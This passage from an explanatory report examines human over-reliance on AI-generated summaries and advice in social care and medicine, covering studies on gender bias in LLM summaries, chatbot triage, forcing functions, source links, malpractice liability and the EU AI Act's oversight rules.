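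Morgan said that the tool had saved staff up to nine hours a week in a pilot and made records more accurate, but he gave no error counts. Bruff said that councils mostly measure time saved, and that those with more money sometimes also assess the quality of records. Parker accepts that a checked AI draft may be as good as the notes an overstretched social worker would have written alone, but nobody can know without comparing both against recordings. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from BASW, the profession's UK association, reports the Institute's warning that individual social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in these notes.

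It matters a great deal to carers whether someone checks an AI-drafted summary. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) ran a survey experiment with carers in England for *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, and Meers described it at the webinar. Each carer read one of three versions of a needs assessment: the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check.

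Ratings fell on almost every measure when the description left out the human check. With the check, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as an individual. Meers describes the version without the check as having no "human in the loop", although the description didn't say whether there was one. Carers seem to have assumed there was no check, whereas readers of a chatbot's answer tend to take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

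The experiment measured whether people approved of a procedure, not whether they believed any particular note. The words "checked by a social worker" would also be true whether the check took two minutes or an hour, so a council could win the public's approval with a check that catches very few errors.

### How summaries describe men and women

A social worker who compares a summary with the record can find a false statement, but may miss a difference in emphasis that appears only across many summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for such a difference using descriptions that social workers at a London council wrote of 617 older people between 2010 and 2020. He used Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each description, identical except for words such as "he" and "Mrs". Four models then summarised both versions at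 six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in the themes or words they used. Google's Gemma gave a different result:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
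| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The difference in physical health terms between the male and female versions is under 5%, so Gemma did not generally ignore women's health. Some individual pairs differ much more. In one, the man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the female version has only "subsequent health complications" for the same illnesses. That phrase is accurate, so a social worker checking it for errors would probably let it pass unless she asked what was missing or saw the male version beside it.

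The word "text" appeared more often in summaries about women because Gemma tended to open them with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which attribute the information to a source. A man's summary would state the needs directly, as in "Mr Smith has care needs." If readers take direct statements as more certain, identical needs could seem better established for a man. This is only a possibility, since nobody showed these summaries to readers.

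Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a term had no basis in the original, or at most one summary in about 1,600. A search for diagnoses would not catch an invented conversation or event, however. The differences came mainly from omitted information, which hedges can't fix.

Rickman argues that playing down women's needs could lead councils to give them less care, or give it later. This is plausible because managers use such records to decide whose case is most urgent. But his study tested only the models' output, without social workers reading the summaries or allocating care, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the original descriptions were no longer than 500 words. A council would need to repeat the test on the system it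 uses, which is possible because Rickman has published his code.

### Patients and the public

People without medical training have even less to check an answer against. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants could not tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. It also reports that participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

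The title slightly overstates this result. Participants mainly struggled to tell good answers from bad ones, and they may have trusted doctors' mistakes just as readily. Their ratings also don't show whether they would have taken the medicine or skipped the appointment.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to make decisions about invented medical situations they were to imagine facing at home. Each person chose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

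| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full situation | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots were no better than the fourth group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. Kim and colleagues also found that people did well without AI, but they had designed their system to be wrong half the time. In this study, the models could usually identify a relevant condition, but the information was lost in conversations with users.

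In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. People also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but people named one afterwards only about half as often. Even if every right answer came from the chatbot, people must have left a correct suggestion out of their answers in nearly half of the conversations that contained one.

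This is closer to underreliance than to over-trust. The scoring gave credit for listing one relevant condition and did not penalise wrong ones, so people would have scored far better by copying down everything the chatbot suggested. But they also chose among the suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those people listed at the end.

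Confidence played some part in a few decisions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it. Bean and colleagues did not vary how sure the models sounded, so these remarks can't show how often tone changes a decision. The study ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. People with real symptoms might take more care, or they might be too frightened to do so.

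In the most worrying pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one reply, so neither could know how easily the advice might have changed. Asking again in a new conversation might have revealed this, but people have little reason to ask twice when they have just received a clear answer.

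## Wording, workflow and rules that reduce over-trust

Readers have little reason to check a clear answer. Better wording can give them one, and so can changes to how people work with the software.

### Rewriting the care-home summary

The unmarked line in the care home was "The resident now has an infection." Five changes would make it easier to check:

| Change | Wording it adds | Support |
|---|---|---|
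| Separate observation from inference | "Woke 7, 6 and 8 times on the last three nights, usually about 2" | Partial. In the puzzle study, a precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points |
| Name the source and time | "Mattress sensor"; "Carer's note, 7:40 today" | Partial. Experiments support links to sources, which do more than name them |
| Say what is unconfirmed | "Cause not known" | Mixed. First-person hedges raised accuracy, but impersonal ones had no clear effect |
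| Give the reason for doubt | "No temperature or urine test recorded" | Mixed. U-Lens led people to errors faster, but in the windmill experiment explanations of uncertainty reduced checking |
| State the check | "Check temperature, pain, new medicines" | Reasoned proposal. U-Lens suggested checks, but its test can't isolate their effect |

Together they give:

> The mattress sensor recorded 7, 6 and 8 wakings on the last three nights, compared with the usual 2 or so.
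> The carer wrote at 7:40 today: "more confused? maybe an infection".
> The cause is not known. No temperature or urine test has been recorded since Monday.
> Temperature, pain, new medicines and sensor position need checking.

None of the experiments described so far compared a complete summary like this with an unmarked one, so the rewrite as a whole is a reasoned proposal.

It quotes the carer because models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they paraphrase it. The nurse still has to decide what "maybe" means, but she can ask the carer. It uses the neutral phrase "cause not known" because "infection not confirmed" might steer her away from infection as an explanation, much as "quite uncertain" put people off the migraine treatment. It includes the word "recorded" because someone may have taken a temperature without writing it down.

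The suggested checks are the riskiest addition. No single check on the list would be conclusive, since a resident can have an infection without a fever, for example. A nurse who works through the four items might still stop there. A language model could also suggest the wrong checks. The care home's clinicians could avoid that by writing a fixed list for each kind of change, such as more waking or less eating.

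The new version has 44 words and the old one has six. If every summary grew this much, a nurse with 20 residents who reads 240 words a minute would spend about three more minutes reading at each handover. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer text also made answers more convincing without helping people spot mistakes. The software should therefore use the full form only for findings that could change someone's care, and report an ordinary night in a few words.

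### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

Some people saw the AI's advice and an explanation right away. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

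| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall scores hardly changed because people using forcing designs rejected more wrong advice but also slightly more right advice, and right advice was three times as common. The table implies that when the advice was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing design and about 72% if they saw the advice at once. Forcing designs could still be worthwhile in a care home, where accepting a false finding may do more harm than rejecting a true one.

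The experiment is weaker evidence for deciding first in particular, because the 48% pools all three forcing designs and the researchers found no significant difference between them. They also tested an uncertainty label by adding the AI's percentage confidence, whenever the system was unsure, to one of the two designs that showed advice immediately. They detected no improvement in people's performance with the label.

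Results are mixed on whether clinicians defer less when they form their own opinion first. In Pesapane's mammogram study, wrong recommendations swayed radiologists almost as often when they came after the radiologists' own reading as when they came before it. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, however, deferred less when a written explanation came after their own diagnosis.

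The 30-second wait would add ten minutes to a handover for 20 residents. Asking the nurse to decide before she sees the summary could take much longer, because she would have to visit the resident or read the notes, and the summary exists to save her that work. Deciding first makes more sense for a few serious decisions, such as whether to start antibiotics, than for every line.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, a small difference that could be due to chance, but they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. The pattern is clearer across individuals, since those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

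### Source links and visible contradictions

People much prefer source links to delays. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither, and asked participants not to search the web.

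| What came with the answer | Agreed, AI right | Agreed, AI wrong | Minutes, AI right | Minutes, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which most uncertainty labels failed to do. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

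Most of the overreliance remained even with links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no links. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Links also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without them), so a link can make a claim seem more credible even when the linked source contradicts it.

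People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they did not. For the nurse with 2,000 summaries a year, that difference would add up to about 34 hours, more than twice the time she would save by catching the errors. A link in care software should therefore open at the carer's sentence, so that the nurse doesn't have to search a week of notes.

Visible contradictions also helped. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, about Brazil, answered yes but gave population figures that come to about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones, and the contradictions did not significantly change how long people took. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and only three explanations had them, so other differences between the questions may explain part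 of the gap.

This suggests that a summary should show the nurse any disagreements in the record. If a carer writes "slept well" about a night when the sensor logged eight wakings, the summary should include both. A fluent sentence that included only one would hide the best available sign of a problem, though the problem may only be a slipped sensor.

Challenging the AI is a poor substitute for looking at the evidence. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions, then revisited them with prompts such as one asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their own answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

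### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask users what they want before answering. These questions can make an answer more useful, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that they also make people check the answer less. In the study, 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision had firm requirements, and two of the three recommendations each participant received violated a requirement. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

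| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions increased acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by similar amounts, so participants relied on the assistant more but were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. Participants who answered the questions also felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They spent less time on the review, but that measure leaves out the time they spent answering the questions, so they may not have saved time overall.

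People accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then respect that choice but recommend a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. The paragraph with the mistake also followed the person's stated preference, which may have made it look right. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

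Even when people later said they had noticed the mistake, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time.

These questions were about preferences. Care software could instead ask the carer for missing evidence, such as whether she took a temperature, which would improve the record. The experiment doesn't show whether such a question would also make the nurse check less.

### Staff training

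The evidence for training is weaker. Wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Qazi's study and the students in Lyell's who had been warned beforehand, though neither study can show whether the training or warnings prevented some errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompting people at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias.

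At 20 hours each, as in Qazi's trial, training 1,000 nurses would take 20,000 hours, less than a third of the time they would need to check every summary for a year. Training could also cover what no label on a finding can convey, such as what the mattress sensor cannot detect. A care home therefore has reason to include training, but the evidence does not support relying on it alone.

### How liability can discourage disagreement

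Staff who doubt the software also have to consider what will happen to them if it is right. In March 2026, researchers from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall published *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist in an invented lawsuit. An AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

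| How the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who found a breach of duty |
|---|---|
| Once, after the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (nearly 75%) |
| Before the flag and again after it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read the scan once, but the figures work out to 41%, still a large difference.

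The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so deciding first may protect clinicians from blame even when it doesn't improve their decisions. But the second radiologist also looked at the scan twice, and jurors may have valued the extra effort more than the early opinion. Both radiologists overruled the AI, which doesn't fit well with the suggestion, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. According to the healthcare publication AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses something.

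Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group with more than 1,300 people. In that experiment's version of the brain scan case, 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

These attitudes could make it safer for a doctor to accept a false alarm than to reject it. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and only 15 show a bleed. A radiologist who overruled every flag would miss all 15 bleeds. If all 15 patients sued and juries sided with them as often as these people did, the radiologist would lose about 11 cases after single readings or 8 after double readings. A radiologist who ordered more tests for all 100 patients would lose none of these cases, but 85 patients would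 have tests they didn't need. Reading twice reduces the pressure to agree with the AI but does not remove it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says patients are the ones who suffer, through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

Real juries hear lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss a case together, so the percentages may not carry over to court. The preference for agreement is not confined to American jurors, though. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, included German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. They rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

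| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. (The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.) The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally saw the doctor as reasonable even when the AI had disagreed. The analysis excluded over 40% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing.

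None of these experiments put an uncertainty label on the AI's output. A doctor might look more reasonable overruling "possible bleed, low confidence" than overruling "bleed detected", but this has not been tested.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias explicitly. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain uses of AI and AI built into certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a supplier must provide such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

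- understand what it can and can't do
- remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Software that only summarizes care notes might fall into neither group.

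Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A supplier could use uncertainty labels to meet this duty or the one in Article 14, and would probably need some testing to know whether staff interpret the labels correctly. But the wording of both duties leaves the method open, and Article 14 does not require a system to show its uncertainty or a supplier to test the display with users.

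Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the law as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Judging by Lyell's students, awareness of automation bias is a weak way to reduce it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require a second check for medical or care summaries.

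Voluntary design advice is more specific about uncertainty than Article 14. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users. The advice to test may be more useful than the advice to hedge, because labels often failed or did harm in experiments.

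### Whether hedging shifts blame to the reader

One objection to uncertainty labels is that they mainly protect the supplier. Suppose a summary reads "possible infection, not confirmed". If the nurse arranges antibiotics and the resident has no infection, she acted on an unconfirmed finding. If she waits and the resident gets worse, she had been warned. In both cases the supplier can point to the label, and the nurse can be blamed. Clinicians' signatures can protect the supplier in the same way. Fox and colleagues found errors in notes drafted by AI scribes, yet they report that the usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note.

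Removing the label would not solve this problem. A nurse who acts on "The resident now has an infection" can still be blamed if it is false, and she has had less warning. Some evidence suggests that openness about errors can protect the reader from blame. In the earlier mock-juror experiment, half of the participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. But they learned this after the event. A warning that the radiologist had seen and ignored might have had the opposite effect.

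The objection is strongest against a general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", which makes the nurse responsible for checking everything. That would take her more time than the summary saved. The rewritten care-home summary draws more of her attention to one finding and shows her what is missing.

Suppliers can also do more of the checking before a summary reaches the reader. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an automatic checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries. Finding what a summary left out is harder than checking what it says. In a trial scheme run by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, an AI judge confused omissions with unsupported claims, which radiologists treated as separate problems.

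The nurse will therefore still have to do some of the checking, and her employer has to give her the time and authority to do it. If she has 20 residents and no time to take a temperature, an instruction in the summary to take one will do little more than create a record that she didn't follow it.
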